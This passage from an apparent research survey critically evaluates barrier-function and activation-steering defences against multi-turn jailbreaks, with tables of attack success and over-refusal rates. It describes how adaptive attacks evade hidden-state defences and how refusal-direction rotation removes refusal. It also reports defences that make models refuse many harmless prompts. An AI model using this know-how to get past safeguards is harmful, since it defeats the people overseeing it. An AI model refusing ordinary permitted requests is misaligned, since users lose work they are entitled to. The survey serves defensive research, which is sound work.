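They prove that the conversation stays safe if, at every turn, B(xₖ₋₁) is above η and B(f(xₖ₋₁, u)) is above η for every plausible message u. This means that no message is dangerous now, and no message can lead to a state in which the next one is dangerous. The condition takes a minimum over messages because the user chooses them, whereas the reachability equation for the car takes a maximum over actions because the controller chooses those. They also assume that the predicted scores are right.

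Nobody can list every plausible message, so Hu and colleagues simplify the condition. They assume that each message in an attack is already the worst one according to the barrier, which means they only need to check that message. This is doubtful, because an attacker who wants to get past the filter has no reason to send the message it rates most dangerous. Their adaptive test has the same weakness, since it favours messages with the most dangerous ratings, which are also the ones the filter is most likely to block. The attack success rate with the barrier in place rose only from 43.0% to 43.5%, but this is weak evidence about attackers who try to avoid detection.

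The training loss has four parts:

- The dynamics loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual reply embeddings.
- The classification loss is the cross-entropy between the predicted scores and the judge's.
- The safe-set loss, with a weight of 100, is meant to put safe and unsafe turns on the correct sides of the boundary.
- The invariance loss, also with a weight of 100, is max(0, η − b(xₖ, uₖ₊₁)). It requires the turn after each early turn to count as safe, and leaves out the last three turns of a conversation, where the harm usually appears.

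As printed, the safe-set loss takes its sign from the network's own prediction instead of the judge's score. With the training threshold of η = 0, it would have no effect on turns the network predicts to be safe and would reward larger violations on the others. This loss could never be positive, but the published training curves show positive values, so the code presumably uses a different formula.

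Adding the invariance loss cut ActorAttack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo from 38.5% to 13.5%. The formula doesn't explain this improvement, because the loss can only push a turn towards "safe", which by itself should make the filter block less. Fixing the early turns as safe may help the network detect what changes later.

At run time the filter computes b only for the message it has just received. It doesn't search over future messages, so any ability to look further ahead has to come from what the networks learned in training.

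### Results and the cost of a tiny threshold

Hu and colleagues trained the barrier on conversations between four automated attackers and GPT-3.5-turbo, then tested it on 200 HarmBench behaviours with several other models. The attack success rates below are averages over three attacks. For MMLU, a blocked question counts as a wrong answer.

| Model | ASR, no barrier | ASR, η = 0 | ASR, η = 0.001 | MMLU, no barrier | MMLU, η = 0 | MMLU, η = 0.001 |
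|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64.3% | 40.7% | 21.7% | 67.8% | 66.2% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 44.7% | 20.7% | 87.0% | 85.1% | 62.7% |
| o1 | 49.5% | 38.0% | 19.3% | 78.5% | 76.8% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.7% | 26.3% | 12.3% | 66.0% | 64.5% | 46.7% |
| Phi-4 | 37.2% | 21.3% | 9.7% | 78.5% | 76.7% | 56.1% |

The headline results use η = 0.001. Raising η from 0 to 0.001 roughly halves the attack success rate, but it also increases each model's loss of correct MMLU answers from about 2% to between 28% and 30%. These effects are large for such a small change, given that b ranges from −1 to 1. The losses are similar across models because the filter responds only to the question. More than a quarter of the questions must therefore have a b between 0 and 0.001, barely on the safe side.

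This damage hardly shows on XSTest, where Llama-3-8B's over-refusal rate was 8.7% at η = 0 and 9.6% at η = 0.001. Hu and colleagues attribute the MMLU losses to general-knowledge questions unlike those in training, a kind that XSTest doesn't test. They recommend η = 0.0005 as a compromise. On Llama-3-8B, the MMLU score fell from 60.0% at η = 0.0004 to 55.8% at η = 0.0006.

At η = 0 the barrier already compares well with fine-tuning. Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on refusals to the same training attacks had an average attack success rate of 25.8%, about the same as with the barrier, but it refused 21.7% of XSTest's safe prompts. The barrier also worked on newer models. On GPT-5 it cut the success rates of the three attacks from 33–36% to 4–15%. The results were less even on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it cut ActorAttack's success rate from 54% to 11% but Crescendo's only from 37% to 30%.

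### An independent test

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested the released barrier with η = 0 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used seven attacks and 120 harmful behaviours. The barrier had encountered two of the attacks in training:

| Attack | In the barrier's training? | ASR, no defence | ASR, with the barrier | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | Yes | 45.0% | 7.5% | 83% |
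| Crescendo | Yes | 74.2% | 60.0% | 19% |
| ICON | No | 86.7% | 7.5% | 91% |
| AMA | No | 48.3% | 31.7% | 34% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | No | 98.3% | 87.4% | 11% |
| FITD | No | 80.8% | 74.2% | 8% |
| X-Teaming | No | 90.8% | 85.8% | 6% |

The average fell from 74.9% to 50.6%. The original headline results were much better, but they used the stricter threshold. At η = 0 on Llama-3-8B, Hu and colleagues reported reductions of 72% for ActorAttack and 20% for Crescendo, close to the 83% and 19% in the independent test. The independent result therefore largely confirms the original on a different model for the two attacks that both papers tested.

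Transfer to new attacks is much less predictable. In a wider set of attacks, the barrier stopped most ICON attacks without having trained on them but barely affected three other styles. Hu and colleagues had found good transfer, but they tested only two attacks left out of training. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate fell from 42.5% to 17.5% for ActorAttack and from 40.5% to 15.0% for Opposite-day. A stricter threshold would probably have stopped more attacks but also blocked many ordinary questions.

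Even at η = 0, full compliance with the harmless prompts in PHTest, another over-refusal test, fell from 93.2% to 82.5%, though it barely changed on XSTest.

Miah and colleagues tested the barrier for comparison with their own defence, TRACE, which trains the language model to write out both an innocent and a hostile interpretation of the conversation before it answers. TRACE reduced the average attack success rate to 14.5%, but its training included five of the seven attacks. Neither method was trained on the other two, FITD and AMA. FITD succeeded 20.0% of the time against TRACE and 74.2% against the barrier, while AMA succeeded 19.2% and 31.7% of the time. With TRACE, the model still complied fully with 93.0% of PHTest prompts, but it has to generate several hundred extra tokens per turn.

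Changing the model mattered less than changing the attack, partly because the barrier's only input is the user's messages. A new attack changes those messages directly, while a new model changes them only through how users respond to its replies. Barriers on hidden states can respond to what the model is computing, but each model has its own hidden-state space, so BRT-Align and BarrierSteer both need new training data and a new barrier for every model.

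## Steering along curved surfaces

A barrier function limits where a hidden state may go, but the edited state may still be one that the model couldn't have produced itself. Later layers have learned to process natural states and may turn an unnatural one into garbled text, which might explain why some of Ministral-8B's answers became incoherent under SaP. Several groups have therefore tried a second kind of constraint, which keeps an edited state similar to the states that arise without steering, though few of their tests concern harm.

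The activation manifold is the curved surface near which a model's natural hidden states lie. Suppose that hidden states have two coordinates and that all the natural ones lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The states (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are both natural, but the midpoint of the straight line between them is the origin, which is not. The path around the circle passes through (0, 1), which is natural. How far a straight step ends from the surface depends on the curvature, which for a circle is 1 divided by the radius. A step of length 1 that starts on the circle and follows its tangent ends 0.41 away from the circle if the radius is 1, but only 0.05 away if the radius is 10.

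Resemblance has to mean closeness rather than an exact match. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a steered state has zero probability of exactly equalling the state that another prompt would produce. Prompts can be listed one by one, and such a list can't fill a continuous space, so almost any edit will miss every natural state. The theorem doesn't establish how far the steered state is from the nearest natural one, so the gap may be small.

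### Natural states and safe states

A state can be natural without being safe, or safe without being natural. Keep the circle, and let the safe set be x ≥ 0:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| On the circle | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Off the circle | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) |

When a jailbreak succeeds on an unsteered model, every hidden state is natural, so keeping states on the manifold does not by itself prevent jailbreaks. A barrier function can give a high value to a state like (3, 0), even though its training data contained nothing similar.

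Meeting both requirements may mean moving the state only slightly farther. From the unsafe state (−0.6, 0.8), the nearest safe state is (0, 0.8), which is 0.6 away but inside the circle rather than on it. The nearest safe state on the circle is (0, 1), which is 0.63 away. In a real model, no one has a formula for the manifold, so each method below relies on an approximation.

### Following a fitted curve

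The clearest evidence that the manifold's shape matters comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues' *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026). They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and recorded the hidden states at layer 28. They reduced these states to 64 dimensions and averaged those for questions with the same answer, which gave one point per day of the week. They then fitted a smooth curve through the points, which form a loop with the days in order.

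To move from a state h₀ to a state h₁, ordinary steering follows a straight line as t goes from 0 to 1:

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

Manifold steering interpolates between positions on the curve. If s(u) is the point at position u, and h₀ and h₁ are at positions u₀ and u₁, then

h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

On a circle of radius 1 with seven evenly spaced days, Monday and Thursday are about 154° apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre and between 0.8 and 1.2 from each day, so it doesn't clearly represent any of them. The midpoint of the shorter arc lies between Tuesday and Wednesday.

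Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's hidden state with each of 50 points along both kinds of path and recorded the probability of each answer. Along the curve, the probability moved smoothly from one day to the next. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not adjacent, and near the middle, words unrelated to the task sometimes became more likely than any single day. They also measured how far the probabilities strayed from those the model gives without steering. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line, and the two totals differed by similar factors for months, letters and ages.

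A second experiment worked in reverse, starting from a natural sequence of output probabilities and searching for hidden states that would produce it. Although the search didn't aim for the fitted curve, the states it found lay closer to the curve than a straight line did. For weekdays, R² (a measure of fit with a maximum of 1) was 0.77 for the found states and 0.42 for the straight line. The fit was looser for ages, with values of 0.47 and 0.24.

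These results have little bearing on complete edits, because both paths end at the same state and a steering method normally jumps to its target without visiting the points in between. The shape of the path matters for partial edits, including a constraint that makes the smallest possible correction, which stops at the boundary between unsafe and safe states. If that boundary crosses an empty region, the corrected state may fall in it, like the midpoint between Monday and Thursday.

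The method also requires knowing the order of a concept's values in advance, and the weekday task is unusually convenient because its answers are the weekdays themselves. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal among the more abstract concepts still to be tested, but refusal may have no natural sequence of intermediate stages to fit a curve through.

A formula from work on image generation shows how curved paths relate to ordinary steering. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use a function e(h) to find a state's position on a learned curve s, then add

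s(e(h) + α) − s(e(h))

If the curve is a straight line, s(u) = c + uw, the difference is αw for every state, so steering along the curve reduces to adding a fixed steering vector.

### Curveball steering

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses kernel principal component analysis (PCA), which doesn't require knowing the order of a concept. It applies PCA as though each state also included products of its coordinates. In the earlier disc example, adding the coordinate h·h made a circular boundary flat. The kernel adds many such coordinates without computing them individually.

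Let φ(h) be the position of a state in the kernel space, and let φ⁻¹ be an approximate way back. The method averages φ(h) over examples with and without the desired behaviour, and takes the unit vector z from one average to the other. During generation, the new state is

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αz) + [h − φ⁻¹(φ(h))]

The term in square brackets restores what would be lost by mapping the state into the kernel space and back, so the state doesn't change when α = 0. A straight step in the kernel space becomes a curved path among the hidden states, and the path's direction and length depend on where it starts.

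However, the path need not follow the manifold. With the coordinates (x, y, x², y², xy), the states (1, 0) and (−1, 0) become (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 1, 0, 0). Their midpoint has x = 0 and x² = 1, which no hidden state can satisfy, so the result depends on how the approximate inverse trades off errors in the different coordinates.

Raval and colleagues tested the method on artificial data whose curvature they could adjust. They placed two groups of points on patches of a sphere with radius 10/κ and embedded the sphere in 512 dimensions. When κ was below 2, linear and Curveball steering performed similarly. When κ was above about 8, linear steering performed much worse because it pushed points off the surface. Above 10, Curveball's points strayed about a third as far from the surface as linear steering's did. Across all combinations of curvature and steering strength, Curveball matched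 or beat linear steering at approaching the target group in 72.9% of cases.

Differences in scale may explain some of this gap. The sphere's radius is 1.25 at κ = 8 and 0.5 at κ = 20, but the steering strengths go up to 20 throughout, so a straight push can be many times longer than the surface is wide. A strength of 5 in the kernel space also isn't the same distance as a strength of 5 among the original points. It would be fairer to compare the methods after pushes of equal length. The threshold of 8 also has no direct meaning for a language model.

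For real hidden states, Raval and colleagues estimated curvature from the ratio of the distance along the manifold to the straight-line distance. The ratio is 1 on a flat surface and π/2, or about 1.57, halfway around a circle. They found that the ratio varied by concept and that many ratios were well above 1. But the paper defines the straight-line distance in the internal coordinates of an autoencoder, a network that compresses the states. If distances in those coordinates were a third as long as the real ones, a flat surface would have a ratio of 3. The result is good evidence of curvature only if the two distances use the same scale.

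The language-model tests used Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. For the first four rows below, the models chose between two answers, and the figures are percentage-point increases in the probability of the answer that fits the behaviour. For the other rows, a judge model scored the tone of free text out of 100, and the figures are increases in that score.

| Behaviour | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
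|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in seven of the eight two-choice comparisons. In free text, which is closer to how people use these models, linear steering did better in four of eight comparisons and tied in one. Linear steering hardly moved Phi's choices but changed the model's tone by 61 to 90 points, so its failure on the choices may reflect the steering strengths or questions used more than a general weakness of the method.

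Corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and power-seeking matter for safety, but choosing an answer about power differs from seeking power. The experiments also increased power-seeking. Whether the method can reduce it too, or resist an attacker, is a separate question.

### Rotating a state without changing its length

Most current models rescale the hidden state to a standard length before each attention and feed-forward block, so these blocks respond mainly to its direction. Several groups therefore rotate states instead of adding vectors to them. If h = (3, 4), adding (4, 0) gives (7, 4) and increases the length from 5 to about 8.1. Rotating h to the direction of (7, 4) gives about (4.3, 2.5) and keeps its length at 5.

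Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate within a fixed plane. One axis of the plane, b₁, is a refusal direction. The other axis, b₂, captures how this direction varies across layers. If p is the part of the state that lies in the plane, the new state is

h′ = h − p + ‖p‖(b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ)

For example, let h = (3, 4, 12), with the plane formed by the first two coordinates. Then p has length 5. An angle of 0° gives (5, 0, 12), 90° gives (0, 5, 12), and 180° gives (−5, 0, 12), all of which have length 13, the same as h. Directional ablation would give (0, 4, 12), which is shorter. An adaptive version rotates only the states that already point towards refusal.

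Vu and Nguyen tested this on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 104 harmful instructions. As they rotated the angle through a full circle, the models changed from refusing to complying and back again, although the effect on Gemma-2-9B was weak. Rotating in a randomly chosen plane had little or no effect on five of the six models. Steering mostly preserved scores on general benchmarks, but without the adaptive rule, both 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text.

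This is one of the few results here that directly concern refusal, but it mainly shows how to remove refusal. The unsteered models gave almost no harmful answers to these plain requests, so a defence had almost nothing to improve. Jailbreak prompts would be a better test, but the adaptive rule might fail on them. If a jailbreak works by turning the state away from the refusal direction, the rule will not change that state.

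When asked to create a hoax website, Qwen2.5-7B refused at a rotation of 20° and complied at 200°. At 100°, it declined to create a real one, then offered a fictional example that described how such a site would spread misinformation. An intermediate angle can therefore produce an answer that sounds like a refusal but still helps with the request. *Selective Steering* (2026) builds on this method by choosing which layers to rotate.

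You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, rotate the whole state towards a target direction μ, which they compute from truthful and untruthful answers. If θ is the angle between the state and μ, a strength t between 0 and 1 turns the state through tθ. The formula for its new direction, where ĥ is the state scaled to length 1, is

ĥ′ = [sin((1 − t)θ)ĥ + sin(tθ)μ] / sin θ

The method then restores the original length. With t = 0.5, a state at right angles to μ turns by 45°. With t = 1, every state points along μ and keeps only its original length.

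A gate sets t for each state. It computes a score that simplifies to δ = −tanh(κ cos θ), where κ controls how sharply the score changes, and leaves the state alone if δ is at or below a threshold β. Like a constraint, the gate therefore defines a region of allowed states, those within a certain angle of μ, and has no effect inside it. Outside the region, t grows in proportion to the excess of δ over β, up to a limit. The state may still be outside the region after steering. For example, with κ = 1, β = 0 and a scaling factor of 0.5, the boundary is at 90°, and a state at 100° turns by 8.6° to 91.4°.

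On TruthfulQA, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average multiple-choice score from 38.2% to 53.2%, while the best competing method reached 42.1%. For free answers, You and colleagues multiply the share that are truthful by the share that are informative, and this score rose from 48.2% to 54.6%. But keeping the length constant did not protect the model from strong edits. In a separate test on the base version of the model, they varied the maximum strength:

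| Maximum strength | Truthful | Informative | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 37.9% | 95.8% | 36.2% |
| 0.5 | 59.2% | 91.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.8 | 93.6% | 25.3% | 23.7% |
| 1.0 | 96.9% | 11.7% | 11.4% |

At full strength the model almost never said anything false because it rarely said anything informative. This is the same trade-off as over-refusal.

Preserving a state's length only weakly constrains it to the manifold. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the states of a given length form a sphere of 4,095 dimensions, and even a random vector lies on it once scaled to that length. The comparison by Zhao et al. includes Householder Pseudo-Rotation, an earlier method that changes a state's direction but not its length. They measured perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns the text low probability, as it does with garbled text. The method raised perplexity from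 16.0 to 83.5 on Falcon-7B, but only from 19.1 to 21.2 on Llama-3.1-8B.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied seven language models and found that concepts depend mainly on the direction of the hidden state, but that its length still affects the stability of steering and its later effects. One reason may be that each block adds its output to the state, so if steering makes the state longer, later blocks change its direction less. For example, adding (0, 5) to (5, 0) turns it by 45°, while adding the same vector to (50, 0) turns it by less than 6°.

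Rotation doesn't always beat a straight push. *GGSS* (2026) compared the two for reducing bias in models that process both images and text, using the same rule for when to intervene. At 4 and 7 billion parameters, the difference was within sampling noise. At 12 billion, rotation reduced bias significantly more, and the straight push lowered the score on a general benchmark by 6.3 percentage points, while rotation preserved it. The 12-billion-parameter model also came from a different family, so this comparison isn't enough to conclude that larger models need rotation.

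### Invertible transformations

A rotation is a simple edit in the right coordinates. On the circle, we can describe each state by its distance from the centre and its angle, add 90° to the angle, and convert back. More generally, if F is an invertible transformation that straightens the manifold, we can steer with

h′ = F⁻¹(F(h) + αv)

Because F is invertible, this needs no correction like the one in square brackets in Curveball's formula. To keep a state natural, F also has to map the manifold to a flat surface, and v has to point along that surface.

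Hidden states have thousands of coordinates, so researchers have to learn the transformation. One candidate is a flow, which moves each point according to a learned differential equation. Running the equation backwards undoes the change. *UniSteer* (2026) trains a flow on hidden states and uses text to guide the edit. TruthFlow, another method in Zhao et al.'s comparison, uses a flow to generate a separate steering vector for each state.

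TruthFlow's results there show that a flexible transformation does not necessarily beat a simple one. On Llama-3.1-8B, its combined truthfulness score was 51.8%, compared with 51.7% for adding one fixed vector. On Mistral-7B, it scored 49.5% to the fixed vector's 45.9%, but its perplexity on a toxicity test was twice as high. Zhao et al. ran these comparisons to evaluate a competing method, though they used the original code.

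### Following a density ratio

The barrier function of that competing method, ODESteer, is the logarithm of a density ratio, which compares how common states near h are among desirable examples (p₊) and undesirable ones (p₋):

b(h) = ln[p₊(h)/p₋(h)]

Zhao et al. estimate b with logistic regression on 8,000 features that approximate products of coordinates, so its boundary can curve. They then move the state up the slope of b at constant speed:

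dh/dt = ∇b(h)/‖∇b(h)‖

The movement lasts for a fixed time T, divided into ten steps, with the direction recalculated at each step. The speed is 1, so every state travels a path of length T. T was about 4 to 6 for Llama and 20 to 23 for Falcon.

A constraint would move an unsafe state only until b reached zero and would leave safe states alone. ODESteer moves both kinds of state until a fixed time T. With b(x) = x − 1 and T = 5, a safe state at x = 3 moves to 8, and an unsafe state at x = −9 moves to −4, where it is still unsafe. Zhao et al. use a theorem that a state will eventually enter the desirable region and stay there if b always rises. With continuous movement, a rising b does keep the state in the region once it enters, but the state may never enter, because b could rise forever from −2 towards −1 without reaching zero. Even if the state would eventually enter, the method may stop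 first.

Following the ratio can also lead away from the manifold. Suppose desirable states are normally distributed around x = 1 and undesirable ones around x = −1, both with a variance of 1. Then b(x) = 2x, which rises without limit. Both kinds of state are rare at x = 10, but the ratio is enormous because undesirable ones are much rarer. ODESteer's small steps follow the curves of b, which may differ from those of the manifold.

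The small steps also account for little of the method's success. Zhao et al. compared it with a linear probe whose weights serve as the steering vector, and with a version that uses the curved b but takes a single step. The combined truthfulness scores were:

| Model | Unsteered | Linear probe | Curved b, one step | Curved b, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.0% | 34.7% | 40.8% | 42.2% |
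| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 46.4% | 58.1% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 54.4% | 62.1% | 63.2% |

Between 81% and 88% of the improvement over the linear probe came from the first step. The benefit therefore came mainly from learning a curved boundary, which gave each state a better direction, while following a curved path added one or two points. Toxicity showed the same pattern. On Llama, it fell from 0.226 to 0.185 with the linear probe, 0.123 with one step and 0.116 with ten.

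*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) combines a density ratio with movement along a sphere, which keeps the activation's length constant. Across four models, the method beat earlier ones in nearly all tests of helpfulness, truthfulness and toxicity. Toxicity is the closest of these to harmfulness, but a harmful answer isn't always offensive.

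### Joining the two constraints

A complete combination would learn a safe set from examples of harm, intervene only when a state leaves that set, and choose a new state that is both safe and close to the manifold. None of the methods above does all of this. Spherical Steering switches off inside a certain region, but that region concerns truthfulness, and the edit may not move a state all the way into it. The closest work on harm is *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), which combines risk scores for several categories of harm with a rotation that preserves length. It defended models better than a matched additive edit, and both edits left most harmless states near their original positions. This is the best sign so far that how a state is moved matters for safety, though a sphere only roughly approximates the manifold.

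BarrierSteer's update adds a vector to a state, which can change the state's length. The easiest remedy, restoring the original length afterwards, can undo the correction. In the earlier example, projection onto the constraint 3x + 4y ≤ 5 moved the state (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8), which shortened it from 5 to 1. Scaling the result to a length of 5 gives (3, 4) again.

The method would have to satisfy both conditions together:

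minimise ‖h′ − h‖ subject to b(h′) ≥ 0 and ‖h′‖ = ‖h‖

In this example, one of the two nearest solutions is about (−3.3, 3.7), which is 6.3 units from the original state instead of 4. If the constraint were 3x + 4y ≤ −30, there would be no solution, because the lowest value 3x + 4y can take for a state of length 5 is −25. A halfspace always has a nearest point, but its overlap with a sphere or an activation manifold can be empty. A combined method would then have to drop one of the two requirements or stop the answer.

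## How the boundaries hold up in tests

Most of the methods that keep edited states natural have not been tested against jailbreaks. SaP and BarrierSteer have been, and both papers report large drops in attack success. BarrierSteer's drops are most reliable against prompts that attackers prepared in advance. When attackers optimise their attack with the defence switched on, BarrierSteer protects one model almost completely and another hardly at all.

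### The main experiment

Tran and colleagues defended four open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They trained the barriers on 320 HarmBench behaviours and tested them on the other 80. The training and test prompts came from the same nine attack methods, which range from plain requests and jailbreaks written by people to automated searches for text that makes a model comply. None of the nine takes the defence into account, so Tran and colleagues also tested the barriers against a tenth, adaptive attack that they had kept out of training.

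| Model | ASR, undefended | ASR, SaP | ASR, BarrierSteer | Adaptive ASR, BarrierSteer | Over-refusal, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50% | 8.00% | 0.00% | 53.0% | 32.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19% | 23.91% | 0.83% | 19.6% | 21.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.06% | 6.88% | 1.28% | 1.6% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89% | 5.35% | 0.66% | 24.8% | 29.4% |

The over-refusal column gives the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model refused. The scores for general ability were:

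| Model | MMLU, undefended | MMLU, SaP | MMLU, BarrierSteer | GSM8K, undefended | GSM8K, SaP | GSM8K, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.86% | 71.86% | 71.87% | 74.22% | 73.72% | 73.65% |
| Ministral-8B | 64.73% | 64.47% | 63.07% | 64.22% | 64.67% | 62.55% |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.47% | 46.57% | 46.56% | 20.92% | 20.92% | 20.94% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.69% | 55.69% | 55.65% | 24.94% | 12.63% | 12.95% |

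On all four models, BarrierSteer did better against the nine ordinary attacks than every other defence tested. One of those defences, Self-Reminder, only adds sentences to the prompt and the system message asking the model to be responsible. It lowered the attack success rate to 12.89% on Gemma, 20.25% on Ministral, 3.22% on Llama and 9.08% on Qwen. It did better than SaP on Ministral and Llama, but much worse than BarrierSteer.

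An attack that fails on all 80 test behaviours could still succeed on almost 4% of similar ones. Results also vary between training runs. On Ministral, the average attack success rate and its spread are consistent with four runs whose barriers stopped every attack and a fifth whose barrier let through about 4% overall, including a third of the prompts from one method.

Tran and colleagues also ran four broader tests on Gemma, covering instruction following, truthfulness, conversation and difficult science questions. Gemma with BarrierSteer scored 7.15 out of 10 on conversation, compared with 7.19 for the undefended model, and the two were within one percentage point of each other on the other three tests.

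### What the adaptive attack found

An attacker who optimises against a defence that reads hidden states can often evade it. BarrierSteer stopped every ordinary attack on Gemma, but an attack optimised against BarrierSteer succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 70% on the undefended model.

That 53% is an average of very different results, with a standard deviation of 23 points. At every α, Gemma's adaptive and over-refusal figures are consistent with half of the runs giving one result and half another. At the setting in the table, the two results would be 32% and 74%, so one barrier would have cut the attack's success rate by more than half and the other would not have reduced it at all.

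A second experiment in the appendix, which varies the smoothing parameter κ, repeats one of the settings from the α sweep but gives different averages:

| Gemma-2-9B, α = 0.2, κ = 100 | Adaptive ASR | Over-refusal | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the α sweep | 64.0% | 33.8% | 73.5% |
| In the κ sweep | 54.0% | 38.5% | 67.4% |

The averages and spreads agree if the κ sweep includes a third barrier that the α sweep leaves out. That barrier would have let through only 34% of adaptive attacks, but it would also have refused 48% of the safe prompts and scored 55% on GSM8K. This is a reconstruction from summary figures, and there may be a good reason for the omission. If the reconstruction is right, the Gemma row in the main results is based on only two barriers. Including the third would probably make the defence look better against the adaptive attack and worse on harmless prompts.

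The adaptive test is also small. Most of its results are consistent with each run being scored in steps of two percentage points, which implies 50 prompts. With so few prompts, a single run can easily be ten points off by chance.

On Gemma, Tran and colleagues raised the correction strength α from 0.001 to 1, but the adaptive attack's success rate stayed between 53% and 73% with no clear trend. If the barrier were detecting these attacks but correcting them too weakly, a thousandfold increase in strength should have made a difference. More likely, the attack finds hidden states that the barrier classifies as safe, so BarrierSteer never intervenes. Recording the value of b during successful attacks would show whether this happens.

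Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a near-zero success rate for ordinary attacks doesn't mean absolute robustness. They also say that BarrierSteer "consistently improves over the undefended model" under adaptive attack. This fairly describes the averages in their main table, but not every setting they tried.

### The choice of steering strength

The paper's text gives α = 0.01 for the main results. Only the Qwen row matches the appendix at that strength, while the rows for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match α = 0.1. The difference is large:

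| Model | Adaptive ASR, α = 0.01 | Adaptive ASR, α = 0.1 | Over-refusal, α = 0.01 | Over-refusal, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 35.0% | 32.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 61.3% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 21.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.7% | 1.6% | 43.6% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 24.8% | 12.7% | 29.4% | 60.1% |

At α = 0.01, the adaptive attack did slightly better on Gemma with the defence than without it, though the three-point gap could easily be due to chance. The success rate of ordinary attacks on Ministral would also be 8.57% instead of 0.83%. At α = 0.1, Qwen refuses 60% of safe prompts. No single value in the sweep gives good results on all four models.

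Choosing α separately for each model is reasonable, and Tran and colleagues recommend choosing it to suit the deployment. But it should be chosen using different prompts from those in the final test. Otherwise the results show how well the method can do with the α that turned out best on the test, which a developer facing new attacks can't know in advance.

The full sweep on Qwen shows what extra strength costs:

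| α | ASR | Adaptive ASR | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.20% | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.66% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.06% | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 1.3% | 69.7% | 43.6% | 10.7% |
| 1 | 0.00% | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

The ordinary attack success rate is below 1% in every row, so it is useless for choosing α. The trade-off only appears in the other columns. At the higher strengths, some of the resistance to the adaptive attack must come from the model refusing most requests, regardless of who makes them.

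Over-refusal is easy to miss, and the first version of the paper didn't measure it. That version used a different rule for combining constraints, which keeps only the two most violated, and reported an attack success rate of 0.70% on Qwen with α = 0.3. MMLU fell only from 55.69% to 54.61%, and Tran and colleagues called the decline in ability "remarkably graceful" as α rose. In the second version, which did measure over-refusal, the model refused 70% of XSTest's safe prompts at the same setting. MMLU answers are single letters, so a model can keep its score while refusing most requests that need a written answer.

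Ministral seems to degrade sharply between α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, with over-refusal rising from 21% to 68% and its GSM8K score falling from 63% to 10%. But the averages imply five training runs at the first setting and three at the second, so some of the change may come from which barriers Tran and colleagues included. The GSM8K score is also lower at α = 0.01 (53%) than at α = 0.1, the opposite of what we would expect if only the strength had changed. Testing the same barriers at every strength would isolate the effect of strength.

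### A fall in maths scores that every method shares

Qwen's GSM8K score falls by about half with BarrierSteer, from 24.94% to 12.95%. The steering itself may not be the cause, because the score falls to nearly the same level with every steering method that has a published score. It is 12.63% with SaP. In the first version of the paper, adding a fixed vector gives 12.43% and ablating a fixed direction gives 13.12%. BarrierSteer with α = 0.001, a tenth of the strength in the main results, gives 13.03%.

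These methods change the hidden states in quite different ways, and two of them are supposed to leave safe states alone, so it is unlikely that they would all do the same damage to arithmetic while barely affecting MMLU. The damage more likely comes from something the steered runs share, such as a difference in how the evaluation code formats the questions or generates the answers. Running the steering code with the correction set to zero would show whether this is the cause. If the score is still about 13%, steering at low strength barely lowers Qwen's score, and steering causes only the further fall to 7.3% at α = 1.

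If the steering is the cause after all, SaP and BarrierSteer must be wrongly flagging school mathematics as unsafe, which would be a serious fault in both.

### Why SaP did worse than in its own paper

SaP scored far better when Chen and colleagues tested it themselves. The ordinary rates from their paper, below, leave out the adaptive attack:

| Model | Ordinary ASR, own paper | Ordinary ASR, re-run | Adaptive ASR, own paper | Adaptive ASR, re-run |
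|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.05% | 6.88% | 2% | 76% |
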